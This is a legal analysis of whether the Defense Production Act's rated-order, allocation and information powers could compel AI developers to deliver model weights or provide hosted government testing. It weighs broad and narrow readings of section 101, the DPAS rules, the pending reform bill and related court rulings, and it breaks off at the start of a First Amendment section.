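# Whether the Defense Production Act could compel delivery of AI model weights or testing access

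## How rated orders and allocations work

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a federal law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defense. Under section 101, the President can require a company to accept a government order, fill it ahead of other work, and distribute materials, services and facilities as directed. Administrations have used the Act for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula deliveries, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It is unsettled whether section 101 also applies to companies that train AI models.

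The government might want an AI developer to deliver a copy of its model weights or to provide hosted testing. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware. In hosted testing, government testers use the model while it stays on the computers of the developer or its cloud provider. Delivering weights takes a single transfer, which leaves the developer with its own copy but cannot be undone. Hosted testing uses computing capacity, and usually some staff time, for as long as the tests run.

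### Origins and structure

The Act became law on September 8, 1950, less than three months into the Korean War. Congress wanted the Truman administration to be able to meet the war's industrial and economic demands. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) was much broader than the law now in force. It provided for priorities and allocations, requisitioning of property, loans to expand production, price and wage controls, settlement of labor disputes, and credit controls.

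Three of the Defense Production Act's original seven titles remain. Title I contains section 101, Title III covers financial help for producers, such as loans and purchase commitments, and Title VII holds definitions and general provisions, including a separate power to obtain information from businesses. The powers over prices, wages, labor disputes and credit ended in 1952 and 1953, and the power to requisition and condemn property ended on June 30, 1953. Because the Act no longer contains an express power to take property outright, a President who wanted model weights under it would have to frame the demand as a rated order or an allocation.

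The Act's definition of "national defense" has grown and now covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that a law made for war mobilization has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. He mainly criticizes subsidies, which come under Title III, but the same definition governs section 101. A program to test AI models for military use, or for threats to critical infrastructure, would probably fit the definition fairly easily. The harder legal questions are about what the government can order once a program qualifies.

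### Section 101's three powers

Section 101(a) is one long sentence with three powers in it.

The first power, priority, lets the President require that work under a contract or order he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" come before work under any other. It applies only to orders a company already has.

The second power, compulsory acceptance, lets the President require any person he finds capable of performing such an order to accept it and carry it out, even if that person is unwilling. Congress granted this power "for the purpose of assuring such priority". Those words can be read as explaining why the power exists, or as limiting it to reprioritizing work a company already does. Congress excluded employment contracts from both powers, so the President cannot use either one to draft a developer's engineers.

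Third, the President can allocate materials, services and facilities in the manner, on the conditions and to the extent he deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. An allocation controls how a company distributes or uses what it has, whether or not the government buys anything.

Section 101(b) bars the President from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the President finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot be met without significant dislocation and appreciable hardship in that market. Section 101(d) requires each agency with delegated authority to issue final rules, through the ordinary federal rulemaking process, that set standards and procedures for using the powers in "both emergency and nonemergency conditions". An agency that sends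 an order to an AI developer therefore acts under published rules that the developer can read.

### From a defense program to an order

The Commerce Department administers the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), the most relevant set of rules here. A rated order is one that carries a priority rating under DPAS. Rated orders are routine in defense contracting, and most never lead to a dispute.

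Under Executive Order 13603, which President Barack Obama signed in 2012, agencies may use section 101 only to support programs that a designated official has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that determination for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for most of the rest. Each determination covers a whole program, so a contracting officer does not need a new one for each purchase.

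The same executive order divides the President's authority among departments by resource. As issued, it gave food to Agriculture, energy to Energy, health resources to Health and Human Services, civil transportation to Transportation and water to Defense. Commerce received all other materials, services and facilities, which would most naturally include an AI model. President Donald Trump has since changed some of these delegations. In September 2026, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), he let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy authorities independently. Commerce authorizes other agencies, chiefly the Defense Department, to place rated orders for their own approved programs. The department that wants the goods is therefore often not the one that writes the rules, which becomes important when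 a company refuses.

An agency then assigns the order one of two ratings, DO or DX. DO orders take preference over unrated orders, and DX orders take preference over both DO and unrated orders. Agencies reserve DX for programs of the highest national priority. A second symbol identifies the program. For example, an order marked DO-A1 belongs to a military aircraft program.

A letter demanding a company's cooperation is a rated order only if it contains the four elements required by section 700.12 of the DPAS rules: the priority rating, a required delivery date or dates, the signature of an authorized individual, and a statement that this is a rated order certified for national defense use which the recipient must handle under the DPAS rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), phrases such as "as soon as possible" do not count as a delivery date. If an agency has a standing contract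 under which it calls for items from time to time, each call needs its own delivery date and counts as rated only from the day the supplier receives it. An agency that wanted repeated rounds of hosted testing under one framework agreement would therefore have to set a date for each round.

### Acceptance and rejection

Section 700.13 governs what the company does next. This summary uses the 2019 edition, in which the section's latest amendment is from August 2014.

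- A company must accept every rated order it receives, unless one of the exceptions below applies, and must fill it regardless of any other orders it has accepted. It may not charge higher prices or impose different terms than it does for comparable unrated orders.
- A company must reject an order that it cannot fill by the delivery date, but must then offer the earliest date it can meet. Conflicts with unrated or lower-rated orders are not a sufficient reason to reject.
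- A company must also reject a DO order that would interfere with DO or DX orders it accepted earlier, and a DX order that would interfere with earlier DX orders. Again it must offer the earliest possible date.
- A company may reject an order, so long as it does not discriminate among customers, in five cases:
  1. The buyer will not or cannot meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
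  2. The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
  3. The order is for an item the company makes, acquires or provides only for its own use, and it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the portion of production it sold in that time, whichever is greater.
  4. The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This ground is not available against the U.S. government.
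  5. Accepting or performing the order would violate another Commerce Department rule or order under the Act or related statutes.
- A company must accept or reject in writing within 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and must give reasons if it rejects. For some emergency preparedness orders the agency can set a much shorter limit: as little as 6 hours if a hazard has already occurred, or 12 hours if one is imminent.

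An AI developer would invoke the first three grounds for optional rejection. A company that sells access to its models over the internet but has never sold a copy of the weights could call the weights an item it does not supply. If it uses an unreleased model only for its own research, it could call that model an item for its own use. If an agency demanded access without the usage restrictions in the company's standard contract, the company could reply that the buyer will not meet its regular terms.

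The mandatory and optional rejection rules both open with the words "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so Commerce can tell a company to accept an order it could otherwise refuse. The extent of this power depends on the statute as well as the rule, because Commerce cannot direct anything that section 101 does not authorize.

### Rescheduling and suppliers

Once a company has accepted a rated order, section 700.14 requires it to schedule its operations to meet the delivery date. It has to change its existing schedule only if it could not otherwise deliver on time. In that case, it must delay unrated orders as needed, even if that means diverting goods that are already in production or ready to ship to another customer. If two rated orders of equal priority conflict, the company must fill the one with the earlier delivery date first or, if the dates are the same, the one it received first.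 If, after accepting an order, the company expects a delay, it must notify the customer immediately, giving its reasons and a new date.

These rules suit hosted testing fairly well. A developer has a limited number of processors, and a rated order for a month of testing could require it to delay work for paying customers. The duty to "schedule operations" may also apply to the developer's own training runs, though the examples in the rule concern orders from customers. Scheduling hardly matters for weights because copying a file displaces almost no other work, so an order for weights would depend almost entirely on the government's power to make the developer accept it.

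A company that needs goods or services from others to fill a rated order must place orders with those suppliers under the same rating, and they must do the same with their own suppliers. If a developer runs its models on a cloud provider's machines, it would have to place a rated order with the provider for any capacity the testing required. The provider would then have the same duties as the developer to accept and schedule the order, even though the government never dealt with it directly. When companies cannot resolve a conflict among rated orders, or cannot get supplies in time, they can ask Commerce for "special priorities assistance."

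Allocation orders follow a separate procedure, set out in sections 700.30 to 700.36 of the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* in the Code of Federal Regulations. These include a section on mandatory acceptance. The grounds for optional rejection in section 700.13 apply to rated orders. Willfully disobeying either kind of order is a crime under section 103 of the Act.

### Expiry on December 11, 2026

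Section 101(a), like most of the Act, expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count, but the authority lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. A four-month renewal ended the second lapse, and the annual defense authorization act of December 2025 then moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026.

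The Act's current termination date, December 11, 2026, comes from a stopgap spending law. Section 2004 of that measure, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the date from September 30, 2026, and changed nothing else in the Act. The House cleared the measure on September 1, and Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reported that Trump was expected to sign it.

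Congress had passed no further stopgap by November 30, when *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described another short-term funding measure as the most likely outcome. The administration had reportedly suggested March 31 as the new date, while some Democrats preferred February. Such a measure would probably also extend the Defense Production Act, but it would need a separate provision to do so. The September law funded agencies in one division and extended the Act in another, so a bill that dealt only with funding would let section 101(a) expire.

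If the Act lapsed, the energy powers in section 101(c) would survive, as the U.S. Congress provided in 1975. Several other provisions are also exempt from the expiry date, including the one on government review of foreign investment. The DPAS rules also rest partly on the Selective Service Act, which contains a narrower power to place compulsory orders for the armed forces. But the loss of section 101(a) would remove the main legal basis for an order to an AI developer, especially an order from a civilian agency.

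### The proposal to confine section 101 to emergencies

The most developed proposal to change these powers is H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in February 2026 with two Republican and two Democratic colleagues. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0. According to the action list at wtfvote.us, under *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, the committee voted on March 4 and filed its report on April 15.

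The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), reads the bill as letting the President invoke Title I only to address a national emergency declared by the President, a declared natural disaster, or a public health emergency. On that reading, an agency could not send an AI developer a rated order outside those emergencies. The requirement might still be easy to meet, since the President declares national emergencies.

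The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) places the emergency condition in section 101(b), which covers controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. It adds no such condition to section 101(a), which contains the priority, acceptance and allocation powers. An order for one developer's weights, or for a month of hosted testing, would not control general distribution, so the President would seem to need no declared emergency to place it under the bill. An allocation that decided who could buy access to AI models across the market would seem to need one, but only if a court treated model access as a "material".

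Other changes in the bill would affect AI more directly. The bill would strike "or appropriate" from "necessary or appropriate" in section 101(a), so that the President would have to deem an order necessary. But it would also raise the maximum fine for disobedience from $10,000 to $100,000 and let agencies waive or revise regulations to speed the procurement of "critical technologies" subject to priorities and allocations. If the bill's definition of that term covers AI models, an agency might waive the grounds for rejection in section 700.13 that a developer would rely on, which could leave developers with less protection than they have now, despite the bill's reputation for narrowing Title I.

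H.R. 7688 has not become law, and in mid-August the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate. In June Davidson had also submitted the same text as an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the House's defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. Representative French Hill of Arkansas submitted a rival *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that would extend the Act to 2031 without changing section 101. Submitting an amendment does not make it part of the bill. The House passed the defense bill on July 22, largely along party lines, and Picon (2026), in *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*, reported that it faced difficulty in the Senate, where Democrats were protesting the Iran war. The stopgap that Congress passed in September included none of Davidson's changes to section 101.

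## The case that the Act reaches model weights and testing

Under the broad reading of section 101, the President can require any company that can fill a defense order to accept it, even if the company has never sold what the government is ordering. Officials have been more willing than scholars to rely on this reading. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Act to use the software of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, without the company's agreement.

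Two legal scholars have set out the arguments for the broad reading while doubting parts of it. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, concluded that the Act has broad scope and applies to AI technologies, although he wants Congress to state some of the Act's powers more clearly. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, worked through the arguments that the government and Anthropic could each make. He regards the power to compel new contracts as largely untested.

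### Acceptance by anyone capable

The compulsory acceptance clause lets the President "require acceptance and performance" of defense orders by "any person he finds to be capable of their performance." The clause would have no effect if section 101 covered only existing contracts, because a company has already accepted those. Baker points out that the sentence opens with "performance under contracts or orders," which may imply a contract already in place, and he thinks the text can be parsed either way. Commerce reads the clause to cover new orders. Its rule requires companies to accept "every rated order received," subject to the exceptions, and routine defense contracting depends on that requirement.

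Supporters of the broad reading also argue that compelling a company to accept an order fits the words "for the purpose of assuring such priority," even if the company has never dealt with the buyer. They reason that if the company could decline the order, the government would have no contract to prioritize.

The broad reading relies on the word "capable" to answer the harder question of whether an order can be for something the company does not sell. Congress could have limited the clause to a company's regular products or past customers, but it chose to ask whether the company is able to fill the order and left that finding to the President. A developer that stores a model's weights can copy them, and one that runs a model for its own researchers can probably run it for government testers.

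The Act's definition of "domestic industrial base" gives this argument some support. It covers sources that "would be reasonably expected to provide" materials or services for national defense, as well as those already providing them. But section 101(a) does not use that term, so the definition shows only that Congress had potential suppliers in mind when it wrote other parts of the Act.

Courts are skeptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague laws. Rozenshtein notes in the government's favor that the Act is openly a law for directing the economy, and that Congress clearly authorized some compulsion. He contrasts it with the All Writs Act, the procedural law the FBI relied on in 2015 and 2016 when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. Section 101 expressly grants the government a substantive power to compel production, which the All Writs Act did not. This supports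 the government's claim that it may compel some production, but leaves open whether it may compel a company to supply a product it has chosen not to sell.

### The definitions

The priority and acceptance clauses refer only to "contracts or orders" and contain no list of what an order may be for. Materials, services and facilities appear in the allocation clause, and also in the executive order that divides the President's powers among departments. Commerce can therefore use its delegated authority only for something that counts as a material, a service or a facility. Section 702 of the Act defines these terms and two others that matter for AI:

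- **Materials** include raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and items of supply, along with "any technical information or services ancillary to the use" of such things.
- **Services** include "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" the development of an industrial resource or a critical technology item, or to making, distributing or using one. They also include efforts needed for construction, civil transportation, or "other national defense programs and activities."
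- **Facilities** include all types of buildings and other improvements to real property, except farms, places of worship and private homes, along with services relating to their use.
- A **critical technology** includes any technology that the President designates as essential to the national defense.
- A **critical technology item** means materials "directly employing, derived from, or utilizing a critical technology."

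All but the last of these definitions use "includes" rather than "means," which usually signals that the examples are not exhaustive.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs DPAS for Commerce, copied the definitions of materials and facilities, and most of the definition of services, into Commerce's rules in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). It also defined "industrial resources" as all materials, services and facilities not delegated to another agency, and said the rules may call any of these an "item." The bureau proposed the changes in February 2024 and received no public comments.

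The definition of national defense is unlikely to stop the government. Congress defined critical infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, and homeland security to include reducing the country's vulnerability to terrorism. Tests of whether models could break into a power company's computers, or help a terrorist group plan an attack, would fit at least one of these definitions.

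### Whether weights are "materials"

The simplest argument is that model weights are a product or an article. Some developers publish weights for anyone to download, and customers treat those files as products in the ordinary sense. The Act's definition of materials also expressly covers a "critical component," and the government could call the weights one if the military used the model in equipment that the President had identified as essential to the national security strategy.

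Congress put "technical information" in the same definition as "products," so something does not fall outside that definition just because it is intangible. This counts against an argument a developer could make, that a court should read "products" to mean physical goods because the words around it mostly describe physical goods.

"Technical information" is probably the weaker basis for an order to deliver weights, though it sounds like a natural description of them. The definition covers technical information "ancillary to the use" of another material or product, such as the manual for a radar set. The weights are most of what makes up a model, so it is hard to call them ancillary to its use. The government might argue that "ancillary" limits only "services" and that technical information of any kind qualifies, but the words that follow, "to the use of any such materials," seem to apply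 to both. The phrase would be more useful for obtaining what the government needs alongside the weights, such as documentation, configuration files and perhaps the software that runs the model.

Designating advanced AI as a critical technology would not settle the question either, because a critical technology item has to be made of "materials," and weights would still have to qualify as materials. The designation would mainly help the government with services.

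### Whether testing and engineers' help are "services"

Hosted testing fits the definitions more easily than weights do. If the Secretary of Defense or Homeland Security had approved a program to test AI models, running a model for the testers would be an "effort" needed for a national defense program, so the government would not have to show that the model was a material or a critical technology item. It could also treat the data center as a facility, and computing capacity there as a service relating to the use of a building. Baker suggests that the government might prioritize its access to cloud computing in a crisis, and Rozenshtein notes that agencies already regularly use priority ratings to buy software and information technology services.

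The Act's text also covers engineers' help. If an agency needed the developer's staff to install weights it had received, their work would be a service "ancillary to the use" of a product, provided that the weights counted as a product. If the agency needed them to set up hosted tests, their work would be an effort incidental to a defense program. The government can order technical support from the company, which then decides which employees will do the work. The government cannot draft a particular engineer, and an engineer who objected could still resign.

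The same definition might support much larger demands. Services include efforts needed for the "development" of a critical technology item, and Rozenshtein observes that the government could therefore describe even retraining a model to remove its safety restrictions as a service. He doubts that courts would agree. The government's argument would also allow it to order a developer to train an entirely new model, and a judge who recognized this might well look for a limit in the text.

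Congress placed one limit on Title I that could affect safety testing. Section 104(b) bars using the title to make a private person assist in the production of, or "other involvement in," chemical or biological warfare capabilities, unless the President or a cabinet-level designee authorizes it. A developer might argue that testing whether its model can help design a pathogen counts as such involvement. The government would reply that the tests are meant to prevent such weapons. Even if the developer won, the order would need only a more senior official's approval.

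### Commerce's power to override a refusal

A developer that had never sold a copy of its weights would probably refuse an order for them by saying that it does not supply them or makes them only for its own use. But the DPAS rules let a company reject an order on those grounds "unless otherwise directed by Commerce." That wording was still in place in May 2025, when CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces trade regulations, last checked it. The Code of Federal Regulations records a further change to part 700 in July 2026, so a developer would need to check the text in force on the date of any order.

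Commerce's most obvious way to override a refusal is a directive, an official order telling a company to do something or refrain from doing it. Under section 700.62 a company must comply with every directive it receives, and a directive takes precedence over all rated orders, including DX orders, as CustomsMobile's *§ 700.62* shows. The steps might be as follows:

1. An agency with authority to place rated orders, such as the Defense Department, sends the developer a rated order for a copy of its weights.
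2. The developer rejects it in writing, on the ground that it does not supply weights.
3. The agency asks Commerce for special priorities assistance.
4. Commerce issues a directive telling the developer to accept the order.

A directive for hosted testing would need careful drafting because, unlike a priority rating, a directive does not extend to a company's suppliers unless it expressly says so. If a developer ran its models on a cloud provider's machines and the provider also refused, Commerce might have to direct the provider separately.

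Supporters of the broad reading can infer from this structure that section 101 reaches products a company does not supply. Otherwise, Commerce would have no reason to let companies refuse orders for those products, and no basis for reserving the power to overrule the refusal. Supporters can also cite another part of the rules, where the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified in 2024 that Commerce can authorize a priority rating on an item "not normally ratable" under DPAS.

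The inference is reasonable but not very strong. The phrase "unless otherwise directed by Commerce" also introduces the rules on mandatory rejection, where Commerce can use it just to rearrange delivery dates among rated orders. The drafters may have meant it as a general reservation, not as a claim of power to compel new kinds of products.

The Agriculture and Transportation Departments have written the exception more narrowly than Commerce. Their rules, both in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, let a company refuse a service "not capable of being performed," while Commerce's rule says "not performed." Under the narrower wording, a developer that was able to host tests but had never offered them could not refuse on this ground. Both departments exercise the same section 101 power as Commerce, so they have evidently understood it to cover services that a company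 can perform but does not.

This comparison supports the broad reading of the statute more for testing than for weights. Both departments still let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply. Commerce's rule, which has the wider exception for services, would govern an AI developer. The bureau amended other parts of section 700.13 in 2024 but did not change that exception.

### The view of FEMA and Homeland Security

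According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and its parent department, Homeland Security, seemed to go further on their websites in 2021 and take the view that companies must accept new contracts, even for products they do not ordinarily make. He also finds some support for this view in Executive Order 13603, which delegates the power "to require acceptance and priority performance of contracts" without mentioning existing customers or products.

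FEMA has also published the text of Commerce's rule on optional rejection, which seems to contradict that view. The two are consistent if FEMA believes the right to refuse applies only until Commerce directs otherwise. That is probably the most defensible version of the broad reading, because it gives effect to the exceptions while still letting the government override them.

Statements on an agency's website do not bind a court, and FEMA does not administer the rules for AI models. Such statements are better evidence of how officials might act than of what Congress authorized.

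### The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum

In its 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI examined whether the government could track and license advanced AI development without new legislation. It ranked the Defense Production Act as likely the most useful of the possible authorities, but concluded that existing law could not support a full licensing system.

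The Institute for Law & AI suggested that under Title I the government could in theory allocate AI chips only to companies that met licensing requirements, and order companies that failed to meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The institute called this approach unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, partly because administrations had used priority orders during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production, not to restrain it. It also noted that no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War, but in August 2026 Commerce issued an allocation order restricting exports of certain battery and tungsten scrap, as described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026).

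An order for weights or testing would depart less from past practice than a licensing system would, because it would require a company to supply something for a defense program, as priority orders always have. The memo's doubts about using Title I to restrain development therefore apply less strongly to such an order, though the memo did not endorse one.

### The 2023 order and the power to demand information

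The government has already used the Act on AI developers once, under a different section. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 told Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models," meaning powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the companies had to report on:

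- the training of these models, and the security measures protecting it
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously

The order invoked the Act without naming a provision. The institute inferred from the order's language and from later statements by Commerce that the order relied mainly on section 705. This section lets the President obtain information, require reports, and inspect records and property as necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. Commerce announced on social media that it had begun requiring reports by January 29, 2024, but had published no rule or notice on them when the institute wrote its memo.

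Commerce had mostly used section 705 for surveys of particular industries, each recording conditions at one point in time. It last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The 2023 order instead required reports on an "ongoing basis," which the institute considered unusual. Critics argued that the Act concerns production rather than restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. Both objections were legally dubious, according to the memo, but no one had yet sued to test them. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

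The episode makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act has nothing to do with AI. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the Act, so Commerce, in making its demand, assumed that advanced AI models fell within the Act's scope. But this was one administration's position, and the next abandoned it before any court had ruled on it. Rozenshtein says the precedent "cuts both ways," since showing that the Act covers AI does not make every demand under it lawful.

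The order also required only information, not a product. Developers had to report who held the weights and disclose the results of their tests, but they did not have to hand over the weights or let government testers use the model, so a company could comply and still control its model completely.

### Whether section 705 could reach the weights themselves

The government might try to obtain weights directly under section 705. The section covers a company's records and property, and weights are information stored in files. Baker considers the section clearly written and strong, and thinks it could be as important for AI as Title I. If it did extend to weights, the government would not need a rated order, and a developer could not rely on the grounds for rejecting one in the DPAS rules.

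The section's requirements make this difficult. The government must first define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. It can then ask only for what is necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act, for example to study what the industry can produce. Running a model on military tasks would be hard to justify under that standard. The government could more easily justify testing what the model can do, and could argue that such testing is a form of inspecting the developer's property.

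A developer could also keep the files on its own machines. Under section 705(b), if a company gives the government a certified copy of its records or enters into a stipulation about the information in them, the government cannot require it to produce the originals anywhere other than where it usually keeps them. A developer could offer a stipulation about its model and make officials inspect the weights on site. The government must also keep information confidential if the company asks, unless the President determines that withholding it would harm national defense. These provisions suit business records, which the government reads and files away. They contain nothing about operating what a company hands over or paying for computing time.

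Section 705 has one practical advantage over section 101, which is that under its own terms it remains available for two years after the Act expires. If Congress let the Act expire on December 11, 2026, Commerce might still be able to demand reports on models and test results until December 2028, even though no agency could place a new order under section 101(a) for the models themselves.

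## The case that the Act reaches only what a developer already sells

On the narrow reading of section 101, the government can make a company accept a new order only for something it already supplies. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet would have to serve the Defense Department ahead of its other customers, but would not have to hand over weights it has never sold or retrain the model to suit the department.

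The compulsory acceptance clause still has an effect under this version of the narrow reading. A truck maker that does not want to sell to the Army must still accept the Army's order for trucks. The word "capable" can then refer to whether a company can supply enough of its product, to the right specification and by the delivery date, rather than to everything the company could make if forced.

### A duty that Congress did not spell out

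Baker writes that if the Act is supposed to make companies accept orders for products they do not ordinarily supply, that "ought to be clearly stated in the law." Congress has not done so. Rozenshtein treats that omission as evidence of what the law means now and concludes that the text does not go as far as some agencies have claimed.

Baker was more cautious. He found the text unclear, and he made his remark as advice to Congress on how to amend it. If the text is unclear, a developer arguing for the narrow reading also has to show that courts should resolve the doubt against the government.

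Baker's concern about liability gives the developer one argument that the Act doesn't reach unfamiliar work. Section 707 protects a company from damages for anything it does to comply with an order under the Act. Baker thinks this covers broken contracts with other customers, but not lawsuits over injuries, which are a greater risk when a company makes something unfamiliar. For pandemics, Congress addressed that risk in a separate law that shields the makers of medical countermeasures. A developer could argue that Congress would have done the same in the Defense Production Act if it had meant to push companies into unfamiliar work. This argument depends on Baker's reading of section 707, however. The section refers to "damages or penalties for any act" resulting from compliance, and a court could easily decide that this includes injuries.

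The structure of the Act provides a better argument. Before the President offers loans or purchase commitments under Title III, he must determine, among other things, that industry "cannot or will not" provide the capacity in a reasonable time without help. If section 101 let him order any capable company to make something new, he would seldom need to pay a company that was merely unwilling. This counts against using section 101 to make a developer train a new model, but less against ordering it to hand over existing weights, because copying a file requires no new capacity.

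### What the DPAS exceptions imply

The most concrete support for the narrow reading is that the Bureau of Industry and Security's DPAS rules let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Commerce evidently did not think defense buyers needed a general right to order things companies do not sell.

The exception for items a company makes only for its own use also bases the duty on what the company has sold in the past two years, not on what it could make. For an unreleased model that only the developer's own researchers use, those sales would be zero.

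Experts similarly told Courthouse News during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that a company could object if it did not already produce what the government wanted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI added that the government might try to overrule the company, as the rules allow Commerce to do.

Even without that override, the exceptions would not prove that the statute is narrow, because an agency can choose not to use all its power. The government has also ordered products that a company did not ordinarily make, as when it ordered ventilators from General Motors in 2020. Rozenshtein says only that the rule "partially supports" the narrow reading, which seems right.

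### The major questions doctrine and the tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, the executive branch needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of vague words, before it can use a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used this reasoning to stop the Biden administration from canceling $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" program rules. It used similar reasoning to block a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans that rested on a workplace safety law.

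The most recent major case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026, four days before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. The Court held 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs.

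Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine. No President had used the 1977 law to impose a tariff in its half century, and the government put the economic stakes in the trillions of dollars. Roberts also refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, quoting a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." A developer could use both points, because the government has rarely forced companies to supply products they do not sell, and it could not justify a broad reading of section 101 just by noting that Congress wrote the law for emergencies.

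But the ruling offers only limited support, because a developer that relied on the major questions doctrine alone could struggle to win five votes. Rozenshtein describes the ruling as an application of that doctrine, yet only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of Roberts's opinion. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. The three dissenters would have kept the doctrine out of foreign affairs cases, and might well take the same view of a defense order.

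All six justices in the majority agreed on how to read the text. The 1977 law uses nine verbs to describe what the President may do, and none of them refers to tariffs or duties. Taxing is a separate power, and Congress grants it expressly when it means to.

The government would reply that section 101 is different because Congress did name the power to compel companies to accept orders. An order to one developer would also involve far less money than worldwide tariffs, and would not use the taxing power that the Constitution gives to Congress.

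This is a good reply, but it does not settle what the orders may be for. In ordinary commercial usage, a seller accepts orders for the things it sells. A developer could argue that "acceptance" does not naturally extend to a product it has never put on the market, just as "regulate" does not naturally extend to taxation. Rozenshtein concludes that the government's position gets harder to defend the further a demand moves from priority access to an existing product. On that view, the doctrine would be a much stronger objection to an order for retraining than to an order for the kind of access a developer already sells.

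### The Apple cases

Rozenshtein's closest analogy for forced retraining is the government's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. The government made many such requests, and the two best known were for different kinds of help.

*In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc.* (Orenstein, 2016) concerns an iPhone 5s that drug investigators in New York had seized from a man named Jun Feng. Neither they nor the FBI could get past the passcode, so in October 2015 the government asked James Orenstein, a federal magistrate judge, to order Apple to bypass it. Apple could already unlock phones that ran this older operating system and had done so at least 70 times, so it would not have had to invent anything. It supplied technical wording for the proposed order, but said it would act only if a court lawfully required it to.

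On February 16, 2016, a federal court in California ordered Apple to create new software to circumvent the security features of another iPhone so that the government could break its passcode.

Orenstein denied the New York request 13 days later. The government had relied entirely on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders in aid of their jurisdiction if the orders are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law." Orenstein read the 1789 law as a way to fill gaps Congress had not foreseen, and he thought Congress had already addressed this issue. A 1994 law required telephone carriers to help with surveillance but exempted "information services," which in his view included Apple. Congress later considered wider duties but did not impose them. He concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer."

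He would have refused even if the All Writs Act had applied, for three reasons:

- Apple had nothing to do with Feng's crimes.
- The work would divert Apple's staff and undermine the security it advertised to customers, and the government plainly intended to keep asking.
- The government had not shown that it needed Apple. In another case, officials had told a court that they had software for unlocking an iPhone.

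At the hearing, Orenstein asked whether, under the government's theory, a court could force a drug maker to supply lethal injection drugs against its conscience. The government had no ready answer, and he took this as a sign that the theory had no limit.

Much of this reasoning would not apply to section 101. The All Writs Act gave the government a weaker basis because it only helps courts carry out powers they already have, while section 101 is itself a power to compel work. A court applying section 101 would not be filling a gap in the law, so it would have less reason to consider bills that Congress had failed to pass. Section 101 also does not require courts to weigh how closely the company is connected to the problem or how compliance would affect its reputation.

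The comparison still helps a developer in some ways. Orenstein protected Apple's refusal to provide a service it could easily provide and had provided dozens of times, so judges may resist compulsion even when the work is simple. The facts of his case are closer to hosted testing, while the California order is a closer parallel for retraining. He also counted in Apple's favor that it had never offered the government the information needed to unlock phones without Apple's help. A developer could likewise distinguish running a model for the government from giving it the weights. But his ruling does not bind other courts, and a judge who found that section 101 clearly covered the order would have little reason to follow it.

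### The First Amendment

Baker expected companies to object on First Amendment grounds if the government used the Act in new ways. The strength of that objection depends on what the government orders.

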